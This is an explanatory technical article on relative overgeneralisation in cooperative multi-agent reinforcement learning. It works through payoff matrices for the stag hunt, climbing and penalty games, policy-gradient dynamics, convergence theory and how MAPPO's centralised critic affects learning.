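# Relative overgeneralisation in actor-critic methods with centralised training and decentralised execution

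## Cooperative games, centralised training and the safe equilibrium

Relative overgeneralisation is a failure of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs (agents) learn by trial and error to do a task together. The agents come to prefer actions that do fairly well with many partner actions over actions that do best with the right one, and so miss the best joint action. For example, two robots might be able to lift a heavy crate together or carry small boxes alone. While either robot is clumsy, the other gets more reward by leaving the crate, so both may end up carrying boxes permanently.

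Researchers have known about relative overgeneralisation since the late 1990s, and it still occurs in widely used methods. They mostly study it in games small enough to write out in full.

### The stag hunt

In such a game, each agent picks one action without seeing what the others pick. Their actions together form the joint action, which determines the reward. In a shared-reward game, every agent receives the same reward, so no agent gains at another's expense and any failure is a failure of coordination.

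The stag hunt sits just outside that class, but it gives the simplest picture of the problem. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use these payoffs, with agent 1's reward first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

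In the usual story A means going after the stag, which takes two hunters, and B means settling for hare.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no single agent can gain by changing its own part alone. The stag hunt has two in which nobody randomises. At (A, A) an agent that switched to B would drop from 4 to 3, and at (B, B) an agent that switched to A would drop from 2 to 0. (In a third equilibrium both agents mix their actions at random.)

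The optimal equilibrium, here (A, A), has the highest shared return. Where rewards differ between agents, "optimal" means Pareto-optimal, so no other joint strategy would improve one agent's return without lowering another's. The other equilibrium, (B, B), is a safe equilibrium, which has a lower return but in which an agent loses little if its partner deviates. Playing B guarantees an agent at least 2, whereas playing A can leave it with 0.

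Christianos and colleagues class the stag hunt as a no-conflict game, in which all agents rank the same joint strategies highest even if their rewards differ elsewhere. Shared-reward games are a special case. The safe equilibrium is puzzling because both hunters agree that (A, A) is best, and only their expectations of each other keep them from it. Against a partner that still acts at random, B yields an average reward of 2.5 and A only 2, so an agent that learns from averages will lean towards B.

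That average is the action's marginal value, which is its expected return averaged over the partners' current behaviour. The marginal value changes with that behaviour, so once the partner plays A nearly all the time, A has the higher marginal value and the problem disappears.

### The climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced two shared-reward games that later work keeps returning to as a first test. Each has two agents with three actions. These are the rewards in the climbing game:

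| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The equilibria are (A, A), worth 11, and (B, B), worth 7. The cell (C, C), worth 5, is not an equilibrium because agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by moving to B. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also moving to B. This climb in reward presumably gives the game its name.

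Action C is the safest choice in this game because it never gives either agent less than 0, whereas action B can give -30. If both agents choose the safest action, they therefore play (C, C). The equilibrium (B, B) is safe only in a weaker sense. It has the lower payoff of the two equilibria, and agent 2 loses only 1 there if agent 1 switches back to C, compared with 11 for the same switch from (A, A).

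The penalty game has a variable in two corners, where k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | k | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1: B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 10 | 0 | k |

The penalty game has two optimal equilibria, (A, C) and (C, A), each worth 10, and a safe one, (B, B), worth 2. If both agents aim for an optimum but choose different ones, they play (A, A) or (C, C) and receive k. An agent that plays B never gets less than 0. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran the game with values of k from 0 to -100 and describe it as harder when k is lower.

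Papers lay out the payoff matrices differently, so it helps to check the layout before comparing published numbers. Claus and Boutilier put agent 2 on the rows and the penalty game's optima at (A, A) and (C, C). Papoudakis and colleagues use the penalty matrix above but list the rows of the climbing game in reverse order. These differences only rename actions or swap the agents, so they don't change either game.

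### Actors, critics and what they may see

A learner can try every cell in a nine-cell table, but real tasks run over many steps and involve far too many situations to list. Agents therefore learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent observes. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually weighted slightly less. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable.

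Returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next, which makes these adjustments noisy. Actor-critic methods therefore train two things. The actor is the policy that chooses actions. The critic estimates expected return and guides the actor's updates by way of the advantage, which measures how much better an outcome was than the critic's expectation for that state. In its simplest form,

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

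where $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s)$ the critic's estimate for state $s$, and $\gamma$ the discount on the future. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

A matrix game played once has no next state, so the advantage is the reward minus the critic's value estimate. Suppose that estimate is 2 in the climbing game. When both agents play A, the advantage is +9, and the update makes both more likely to play A. When agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, the advantage is -32, and the update makes agent 1 much less likely to play A, even though A is its half of the best joint action. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that in actor-critic teams, a negative advantage may reflect teammates that have not yet learned to play well rather than a bad action.

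On-policy methods learn only from data generated by the current policies. Off-policy methods also reuse older data, which they store in a replay buffer and sample during training. This reduces the amount of new data they need, but in a team the older data reflects how the partners used to behave.

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), agents may use shared information while learning, but each acts on its own observations afterwards. The shared information usually goes to a centralised critic, which takes as input the global state and, in some methods, all agents' actions. *GARDEN* (2026), a paper on automatic reward design, uses a typical arrangement in the cooking game Overcooked, where each actor receives its own agent's observation and the critic receives both agents' observations joined together. The critic is not used after training.

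Four CTDE methods recur in the literature:

| Method | How it works | Data |
|---|---|---|
| MAA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic) | The critic values the global state, and each batch of data serves for one update. | On-policy |
| MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) | The critic is of the same kind, but a limit on how far the policy may move lets one batch serve for several updates. | On-policy |
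| COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradient) | The critic values joint actions, and the advantage compares an agent's action with its policy's average while the partners' actions stay fixed. | On-policy |
| MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) | The critic values joint observations with joint actions, and each actor moves towards actions that this critic rates higher. | Off-policy |

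The critics of COMA and MADDPG can distinguish A-with-A from A-with-B because, unlike those of MAA2C and MAPPO, they take the agents' actions as input. Even a critic that had the whole payoff table would not necessarily solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier tested whether similar information would be enough long before any of these methods existed.

### Where the term comes from

Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner keeps one value for each of its own actions and ignores its partners. A joint-action learner observes what the partner did and keeps a value for every joint action. Both use a simple form of Q-learning, which moves a stored value a little towards each new reward:

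$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

with $\lambda$ as the learning rate. To choose its own action, though, the joint-action learner still has to guess what the partner will do. It guesses from how often the partner has taken each action so far, and computes

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i})\,\Pr(a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the partners' actions. This is the marginal value again. The learner holds the full table and then averages it away at the moment of choice.

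The joint-action learners gained little from the extra information. In a plain two-action coordination game they did only somewhat better than the independent learners. In the penalty game with k at -100, random exploration made the two risky actions look so bad that both kinds of learner were almost certain to settle on (B, B). In the climbing game the learners began at (C, C), moved through (C, B) and stopped at (B, B), where the reward was 7 rather than the possible 11. Claus and Boutilier also proved that both kinds of learner, if they explore enough and reduce exploration in the right way, almost surely reach an equilibrium, which may be a good or a bad one.

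The name came a few years later and from another field. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis that later papers usually date to 2004, studied programs in which separate populations of partial solutions evolve side by side. A candidate's fitness depends on how well it does together with members of the other populations. Wiegand modelled two infinitely large populations. Let $x$ and $y$ hold the share of each type of candidate in the two populations, and let $M$ be the payoff matrix. The fitnesses in the first population are then $u = My$, and the shares change from one generation to the next by

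$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{u_i}{x \cdot My}.$$

A type becomes more common in its population when its average reward against the partner population exceeds its own population's average, regardless of how well it would do with its ideal partner.

Wiegand used the term relative overgeneralization for the resulting drift towards regions with "many strategies that perform well relative to the interacting partner". The model can settle at a suboptimal point even with perfect information, no sampling noise and no limit on population size, so the failure is not just due to bad luck or a shortage of data. The outcome depends heavily on each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies (in Wiegand's case, starting populations) from which the process ends at that equilibrium. A broad low peak can have a far larger basin than a tall narrow one.

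Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) applied the idea to learning agents in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, a report first issued in 2005. One of their test problems has a broad peak of height 950 and a narrow peak of height 1050. They plotted one agent's estimate of each action's reward after trying it with 5 or 20 random partner actions. Using the average reward lost the proper ranking of the actions, while using the maximum largely preserved it, especially with 20 partner actions. Coevolving teams that tested each action with a single partner action averaged 960 over 250 runs, barely above the lower peak, while teams that used the best result from ten partner actions averaged 1042.

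From this, Panait and colleagues argued for lenience, a form of optimistic update, which gives bad outcomes less weight than good ones because an agent's partners may have caused the bad ones. They also note that relative overgeneralisation shifts the search from optimality towards robustness, and that robustness may matter more for some problems.

Relative overgeneralisation does not require penalties. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) give a shared-reward game with no negative rewards, whose rows are A (10, 0, 0), B (0, 5, 6) and C (0, 6, 7). The row averages are about 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so agents that average over random partners move towards (C, C), with a reward of 7, rather than (A, A), with a reward of 10.

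Wei and Luke add that the failure needs at least three actions per agent, which seems to conflict with the two-action stag hunt. The shared reward explains the difference. With two actions and partners that choose at random, agent 1 favours B when row B sums to more than row A, and agent 2 favours B when column B sums to more than column A. Adding the two conditions cancels the off-diagonal rewards and leaves the requirement that (B, B) give a higher reward than (A, A). This is impossible if (A, A) is the optimum, so averaging cannot mislead both agents at once. It can mislead both hunters in the stag hunt because they receive different off-diagonal rewards, which do not cancel.

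The three-action rule can also fail when the agents' initial policies are not uniform. Consider a game with a shared reward of 10 if both agents play A, 5 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. If each agent initially plays A with probability 0.2, the expected reward is 2 for playing A and 4 for playing B. The rule therefore holds for shared rewards and uniformly random partners, but may not hold when the initial policies favour some actions over others.

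### Shadowed actions and shadowed equilibria

*Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (Fulda and Ventura, 2007) defined action shadowing, a related term from work on independent learners. An agent's individual action shadows a joint action if it is the agent's best choice given how the others behave, but every outcome it can lead to is worse than that of the joint action. The shadowing is maximal if the shadowed joint action is the best one available.

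Fulda and Ventura list joint-action learning among the remedies, but this is too optimistic for learners that then average the joint-action values over their teammates' actions, as Claus and Boutilier's did. Fulda and Ventura's own algorithm instead uses the table of joint-action values to raise the probability of an action whenever that action has just produced the highest value recorded so far.

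Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, credit the term "shadowed equilibrium" to Fulda and Ventura but redefine it in a way closer to the work of Panait and co-authors. A joint strategy shadows an equilibrium if a single agent's deviation from the equilibrium can bring a lower return than any single agent's deviation from the joint strategy. In the climbing game, a single deviation from (A, A) can bring -30, while no single deviation from (C, C) brings less than 0. So (C, C) shadows (A, A), and it shadows (B, B) for the same reason.

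The terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. Whether one joint strategy shadows another depends only on the payoffs, so it is fixed before learning begins. Action shadowing also depends on what the partners are doing at the time. Relative overgeneralisation is a tendency of the learning process, and Wei and Luke treat it as a particularly troublesome subcase of action shadowing.

Relative overgeneralisation can occur without a shadowing cell. In their own game, a single deviation from any cell can reduce the reward to 0, so no joint action shadows (A, A), yet averaging still leads away from it. The test of Matignon and colleagues also depends on a shared reward. In the stag hunt, an agent that deviates from (A, A) gets 3 while the other gets 0, so a test based only on the deviating agent's reward does not flag (A, A).

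Of the three names, relative overgeneralisation is the most useful for actor-critic teams because it describes what happens to policies during training. Zhao and colleagues use it to describe how agents in policy-gradient methods update on data from partners that have not yet converged, so that the joint policy ends up fitted to those partners' poor behaviour.

### Other ways to end up in the wrong equilibrium

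Game theorists use "equilibrium selection" for the general question of which equilibrium the players reach. Relative overgeneralisation is one cause of a poor outcome. Another is a clash between equally good equilibria, as when one agent in the penalty game aims for (A, C) and the other for (C, A). The terminology is inconsistent. Fulda and Ventura reserve "equilibrium selection problem" for this clash alone, Matignon and colleagues call it Pareto-selection, and Wei and Luke call it miscoordination.

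Matignon and colleagues list three further obstacles: partners keep changing while an agent learns, rewards may be noisy, and partners explore. The problem of exploration grows quickly with team size. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one explores on a given step is $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With ten agents that each explore 5% of the time, at least one explores on about 40% of steps.

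They ran 500 trials per game with WoLF-PHC, which changes an agent's policy slowly while the agent is winning and quickly while it is losing. In the penalty game with k = 0, where in their analysis the only difficulty is choosing between two equally good optima, it found an optimal joint action in every trial. It never did so at k = -100 or in the climbing game. Ordinary independent Q-learning with a hand-tuned exploration schedule succeeded in 97% of trials at k = -100 and 16% in the climbing game. Success in the penalty game at k = 0 is therefore evidence that a team can settle on a convention, but almost no evidence that it can overcome relative overgeneralisation.

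## Working out from the payoffs where training will end

If a game is small enough to write out in full, the payoff table and the starting policies are enough to work out where policy-gradient agents will end up, without training them. An action's marginal value is its payoff averaged over the partner's current policy. Each agent's policy shifts towards the actions whose marginal value is above the agent's mean payoff, and the calculation repeats with the new policies.

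The figures below for the stag hunt, the climbing game and the penalty game are calculated directly from the payoffs unless a source is named. They describe the average update, so real runs, which learn from samples, will scatter around them.

### The update rule

Most policy-gradient methods give each action a score $\theta_a$ and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

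In a one-shot game with a shared reward $r$, let $\bar Q_1(a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b)\,r(a,b)$ be the marginal value of agent 1's action $a$, and let $V$ be the expected reward under both current policies. The gradient for agent 1's score is then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{1,a}} = \pi_1(a)\,\bigl(\bar Q_1(a) - V\bigr),$$

and agent 2's is the same with the roles swapped. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, derive the version for tasks with many steps. There the expected return replaces the reward, and a further factor reflects how often the agents visit the state. Each state therefore has its own payoff table, but its entries change during training because they depend on how well the agents play afterwards.

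The gradient depends on the partner only through the average $\bar Q$. In the climbing game, the reward of 11 for (A, A) counts towards agent 1's value for A only in proportion to how often agent 2 plays A. The factor $\pi(a)$ makes the score of a rarely chosen action change slowly, however good the action is.

### The path through the climbing game

Suppose both agents start by choosing each action a third of the time. The expected reward is -3.44, and the first update looks like this:

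| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: marginal value | -6.33 | -7.67 | 3.67 |
| Agent 1: marginal value minus V | -2.89 | -4.22 | 7.11 |
| Agent 1: gradient | -0.96 | -1.41 | 2.37 |
| Agent 2: marginal value | -6.33 | -5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2: marginal value minus V | -2.89 | -2.22 | 5.11 |
| Agent 2: gradient | -0.96 | -0.74 | 1.70 |

Both agents move towards C. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises agent 1's probability of C from 0.33 to 0.42 and agent 2's to 0.39. The expected reward, which the update is meant to increase, rises to -2.14.

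Later updates continue in this direction until both agents play C nearly all the time. The marginal values are then close to single entries of the payoff table, and the rest of the path is easy to follow:

| Current joint action | Reward | Agent 1's values for A, B, C | Agent 2's values for A, B, C | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 6, 5 | Agent 2 moves to B |
| (C, B) | 6 | -30, 7, 6 | 0, 6, 5 | Agent 1 moves to B |
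| (B, B) | 7 | -30, 7, 6 | -30, 7, 0 | Nothing |

Agent 2 doesn't switch to B straight away, because agent 1 may still play A, which would give a reward of -30. Agent 2 starts to prefer B once agent 1 plays C more than 92% of the time, if agent 1 splits the rest evenly between A and B. Agent 1 then switches to B once agent 2 plays B more than five sixths of the time, provided agent 2 has stopped playing A. Claus and Boutilier saw their Q-learners take the same route.

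The moves from C to B can be very slow. Suppose agent 1 always plays C, and agent 2 plays B 1% of the time and C otherwise. Switching to B would gain agent 2 almost a full point, but the gradient for B's score is only about 0.01, compared with 1.70 for C's at the start of training. The reward curve would look flat at 5, although the team has not reached an equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of stall in another shared-reward matrix game, where training also started from uniform policies. They used natural gradient play, a variant that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage. From about iteration 100 to iteration 400, the gradient was close to zero even though an agent could still have gained by changing its policy. When the steps are small, this variant follows the same kind of rule as Wiegand's evolving populations.

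### How caution feeds on itself

In the stag hunt, if the partner plays A with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $4p$ for A and $2 + p$ for B, so B leads by $2 - 3p$. The lead is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, 1.1 when $p$ is 0.3 and 2 when $p$ is zero. As one agent moves towards B, it therefore gives the other a stronger reason to do the same, which Christianos and colleagues call a positive feedback loop. The loop favours A instead once both agents play A more than two thirds of the time.

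In the climbing game, C's lead over A in agent 1's expected payoff falls from 10 points at the start of training to 5 when agent 2 always plays C. The penalty of -30 matters less as agent 2 gives up B, but the reward of 11 also matters less as agent 2 gives up A. Agent 1's move towards C has the same effect on agent 2's payoffs. By the time the risk of the penalty has gone, neither agent is playing A often enough for the other to benefit from playing it too.

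### How cooperative the partner must already be

These comparisons also give the point at which an agent's preference changes. In the climbing game, let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities with which agent 2 plays A and B. Agent 1 prefers A to C when

$$a > \frac{5}{16} + \frac{31}{16}\,b.$$

Every percentage point that agent 2 puts on B raises the required share of A by almost two points. The table gives the thresholds for some common cases:

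| Game | Preference | What the partner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | A over B | Play A more than 66.7% of the time |
| Climbing, agent 1 | A over C | Play A more than 31.25% of the time, if it never plays B |
| Climbing, agent 1 | A over C | Play A more than 65.1% of the time, if it splits the rest evenly |
| Climbing, agent 1 | A over C | Play A more than 76.6% of the time, if it never plays C |
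| Climbing, agent 2 | A over C | Play A more than 61.4% of the time, if it splits the rest evenly |

In the penalty game, A and C are each worth $(10 + k)/3$ against a uniform partner, while B is worth 2/3. The risky actions therefore win only if $k$ is above -8. For lower values of $k$, the partner must already favour one of the optimal equilibria. If it plays C with probability $c$ and splits the rest evenly, agent 1 prefers A to B when

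$$c > \frac{2 - k}{22 - k}.$$

This gives a threshold of 57% at $k = -25$, 72% at $k = -50$ and 84% at $k = -100$. A harsher penalty leaves the best reward at 10, but the agents need much more agreement before they try for it.

In the stag hunt, the agents reach (A, A) if both start with a probability of choosing A above the preference threshold of two thirds, and (B, B) if both start below it. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which changes faster. The threshold is therefore not quite the boundary of a basin of attraction, because both agents' policies change at once.

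Let $p$ and $q$ be the two agents' probabilities of A. The simplest kind of gradient ascent adjusts these probabilities directly. Agent 1's gradient is then $3q - 2$ and agent 2's is $3p - 2$, so with equal step sizes $p + q$ grows when it is above 4/3 and shrinks when it is below. The basin of (A, A) is therefore the corner of the unit square where $p + q > 4/3$, which covers 2/9 of all starting policies, or about 22%. Softmax policies have a curved boundary that passes through the same balance point, $p = q = 2/3$.

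Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured such a basin in a stag hunt by running policy gradient from a grid of 441 starting points, 27.0% of which led to the cooperative equilibrium. Adding a term that accounts for how an agent's current policy will affect its partner's next updates raised the share to 42.6%. An alternative term that accounted only for the agent's own later updates made no difference.

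Scaling up ordinary policy gradient's updates to match the size of the new method's early ones left its share at 27.2%, so larger steps don't explain the gain. The evidence beyond small games is weak, though. In a test with neural networks on an Overcooked task that requires coordination, every method had a median return of zero.

### Why learning stays at a worse equilibrium

An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone ends up worse off. Both (A, A) and (B, B) in the climbing game are strict. At (B, B), agent 1 would lose 37 by switching to A and 1 by switching to C, while agent 2 would lose 37 and 7 by the same switches. Every alternative therefore has a negative advantage, and because marginal values change smoothly with the partner's policy, these advantages stay negative if the partner deviates only slightly.

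Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, put this into a single inequality. If $\pi^*$ is a strict equilibrium and $v(\pi)$ collects every agent's gradient, then for some positive $\mu$ and all policies close enough to $\pi^*$,

$$\langle v(\pi), \pi - \pi^* \rangle \le -\mu\,\lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert.$$

The left side is negative when the gradients point back towards the equilibrium. The condition depends only on what each agent can gain by itself, so a better equilibrium elsewhere does not affect it.

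The shared reward does not help the agents overcome this. In a shared-reward game, the agents' separate gradients together make up the full gradient of the team's expected reward, so the agents are already climbing the team's objective, but that objective has several peaks. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that, for shared rewards, a strict equilibrium is the same as a strict local maximum of the expected return.

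Suppose that both agents at (B, B) moved to A together, each playing A with probability $\delta$ and B otherwise. The expected reward would be

$$7 - 74\delta + 78\delta^2.$$

If both agents shifted from B to A at the same rate, the expected reward would fall as low as -10.55 and would not get back to 7 until both played A about 95% of the time. The drop is much smaller from (C, C). If both agents mix only A and C, the expected reward falls from 5 to 3.44 and then rises to 11 as they shift towards A. An agent following the gradient would not accept even this smaller loss, but the comparison suggests that a team stuck at (B, B) could reach the optimum with less loss of reward by going back through C.

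(B, B) is fragile under random exploration. Suppose each agent picks uniformly among all three actions with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes its preferred action. Agent 1 stays at B only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 8%. When learning from the safe side, the agents' preferred actions settle at (C, B) between 8% and 12%, and at (C, C) above 12%. The optimal equilibrium (A, A) survives exploration of up to 52%, so the difficulty in the climbing game is getting both agents to A in the first place.

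*Gradient play in stochastic games* also gives a lower bound on the size of the region from which learning is certain to reach a strict equilibrium. The bound grows with the smallest loss any agent would suffer by switching to another action. This loss is 11 at the optimum, (A, A), and 1 at (B, B), so the guaranteed region is larger around the optimum. Learning that starts from uniform policies still ends at (B, B).

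The bound is too cautious to predict the outcome of a run. After the climbing game's rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, the bound certifies convergence to (A, A) only if both agents already play A at least 99.86% of the time. The direct calculation shows that A becomes agent 1's best action once agent 2 plays A 77% of the time, or less, depending on how agent 2 divides the rest. A small certified region is therefore not evidence that the true basin is small.

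By contrast, the same paper proves that an equilibrium in which every agent gives every action some probability is a saddle point, so some nearby policies earn more. A related case occurs in the penalty game with $k$ between -8 and 0. Exact gradients from uniform policies phase out B and treat A and C identically, so both agents drift towards playing A and C half the time each, for an expected reward of $(10 + k)/2$. Tipping agent 1 slightly towards A and agent 2 towards C raises the reward, and so does the opposite pairing. In practice, sampling noise would tip the agents one way or the other, and the team would settle on one of the two optima.

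### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Much of the theory concerns Markov potential games. In these multi-step games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. Every shared-reward game is a Markov potential game, with the shared return as its potential.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, meaning that no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone. The bound on the number of updates is on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound by 4 with exact gradients and by 64 with estimated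 ones.

The proof works because independent gradient ascent by all agents is the same as gradient ascent on the potential. A point where following the gradient brings no further improvement must be globally optimal if there is one agent, but with several it only means that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Leonardos and colleagues therefore state that the process need not reach the potential's global maximum.

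*Gradient play in stochastic games* compares learning separate policies with learning one central policy over joint actions, which can provably find the global optimum. The bound for the central policy grows with the product of the number of actions each agent has, whereas the bound for separate policies grows with the sum. For ten agents with five actions each, the product is 9,765,625 and the sum is 50. The smaller bound is for an easier goal, however, because separate learners only have to find some equilibrium.

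With softmax policies, every deterministic joint policy has zero gradient, even if it isn't an equilibrium, because the factor $\pi(a)$ in the gradient is zero for actions the agent never takes. But softmax probabilities never quite reach zero during learning, and Zhang and colleagues prove that learning still converges to an equilibrium if the points with zero gradient are isolated from one another. Their bound on the time needed depends on $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions during the run. In the earlier example of a team stalled near (C, C), this probability was 1%, which alone would multiply the bound by 10,000.

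They also show that a penalty on very small probabilities, called a log-barrier, removes this dependence. It keeps the probability of every action from getting too close to zero, which shortens the stalls but adds a small bias. The guarantee still covers only an approximate equilibrium. In the climbing game, such a penalty might get a team from a payoff of 5 to 7 sooner without making it any more likely to reach 11.

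The Nash gap is easy to confuse with the optimality gap. The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, while the optimality gap is how far the team's return falls short of the best possible return. At (B, B) the Nash gap is 0 and the optimality gap is 4. A shrinking Nash gap therefore does not show whether the team has escaped relative overgeneralisation.

The optimality gap at an equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves this with a shared-reward game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. They receive 0 if both choose 0, $K$ if both choose 1, and $-P$ if they differ, with $K$ and $P$ positive. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium however large $K$ is. The optimum is also an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by deviating from it would raise the shared reward above its maximum.

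This example shows how bad an equilibrium can be, but not that learning will end there. An agent prefers 1 when its partner plays 1 with probability above $P/(K + 2P)$, which is always less than one half. Both agents therefore move towards the optimum from uniform policies even if the penalty is huge, as Wei and Luke's three-action rule implies.

The theorems also don't cover every multi-state game whose individual states are potential games. Leonardos and colleagues construct a two-state game in which each state is a potential game on its own, but the agents want to be in different states and end up in pure competition. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) states that, outside the shared-reward case, the potential condition strongly restricts how actions may affect later states. The guarantees may therefore not cover a multi-step task built from stag hunts.

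### Can a simple rule predict the selected equilibrium?

Game theorists often use risk dominance to predict which equilibrium uncertain players will choose. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner that chooses at random. In the stag hunt this is (B, B). Garrido-Merchán argues that exploring independent learners converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions, and equates this behaviour with relative overgeneralisation.

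The identification works for the stag hunt but does not carry over well to shared rewards. In Garrido-Merchán's two-action game, the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one, so the two criteria agree. They also agree in the climbing game if one compares only its two equilibria. An agent that switches alone to the other equilibrium's action loses 41 at (A, A) and 37 at (B, B), which makes (A, A) risk-dominant. Learning still ends at (B, B) because of action C, which belongs to neither equilibrium. With three or more actions, it is safer to follow the whole gradient path than to compare equilibria in pairs.

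*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies symmetric two-action games in which agents usually choose their best reply but sometimes make mistakes. If one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case, the agents select it in the long run whether they avoid risk, seek it or are indifferent to it. If the two properties belong to different equilibria, as in the stag hunt, the outcome can depend on the agents' attitude to risk.

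The outcome also depends on the exact learning rule. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs fixed, choosing better replies with exponentially higher probability. Garrido-Merchán finds that this process concentrates on hare in a stag hunt, where hare has the highest potential. For the stag hunt payoffs used here, a valid potential is 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere, so even a method that always found the potential's global maximum would choose the worse equilibrium, (B, B).

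With a shared reward, the potential is the reward itself, so log-linear learning favours the optimum. In the climbing game, at a noise level (temperature) of 1, it would spend about 97% of its time at (A, A) in the long run, whereas policy-gradient agents starting from uniform policies would end at (B, B). A log-linear learner responds to its partner's current action, so its payoff for playing A is sometimes the full 11, while a policy-gradient agent responds to an average over everything its partner might do.

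## What a centralised critic changes and what it leaves alone

In the standard on-policy methods, a centralised critic changes how noisy the actors' updates are and how quickly the value estimates catch up with the partners' behaviour, but not the average direction of the updates. It therefore does not solve relative overgeneralisation, even though it can learn during training that (A, A) is worth 11 in the climbing game, information that agents lose when they average over their partners.

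As before, figures for the climbing game come directly from the payoffs unless a source is named.

### One MAPPO update

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, set out the MAPPO algorithm in full. The agents first act for a batch of steps, and an update then uses that batch as follows:

1. At each step, every agent $i$ has sampled an action $a_i$ from its own policy, given its own observation $o_i$. The resulting joint action has produced one shared reward $r_t$ and a next state.
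2. The critic supplies a value $V(s)$ for each state. These values give the one-step advantage defined earlier, which is also called the temporal-difference error and is written $\delta_t$ here.
3. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights, $A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. With $\lambda = 0$ only the first error counts. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum is the whole observed return minus $V(s_t)$.
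4. Each agent uses $A_t$ to raise or lower the probability of the action it took.
5. The critic moves its values towards the observed returns.

In the fourth step, agent $i$ adjusts its policy to increase the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i)},$$

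plus a small bonus for randomness. When the update begins, the old and new policies are the same and $\rho_i$ is 1, so the gradient is just $A_t \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, the ordinary policy gradient. The clip matters only on later passes through the same batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, one batch can lower agent 1's probability of A in the climbing game from 0.33 to about 0.27, and the next batch continues from there. This kind of clipping slows the move away from A without reversing it. (Clipping the advantage itself is a different technique, which optimistic methods use.)

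With uniform policies in the climbing game, the advantage is 14.44 when both agents play A and -26.56 when agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B. In the second case, agent 1 makes A less likely and agent 2 makes B less likely, because both update with the same advantage regardless of which agent caused the bad result.

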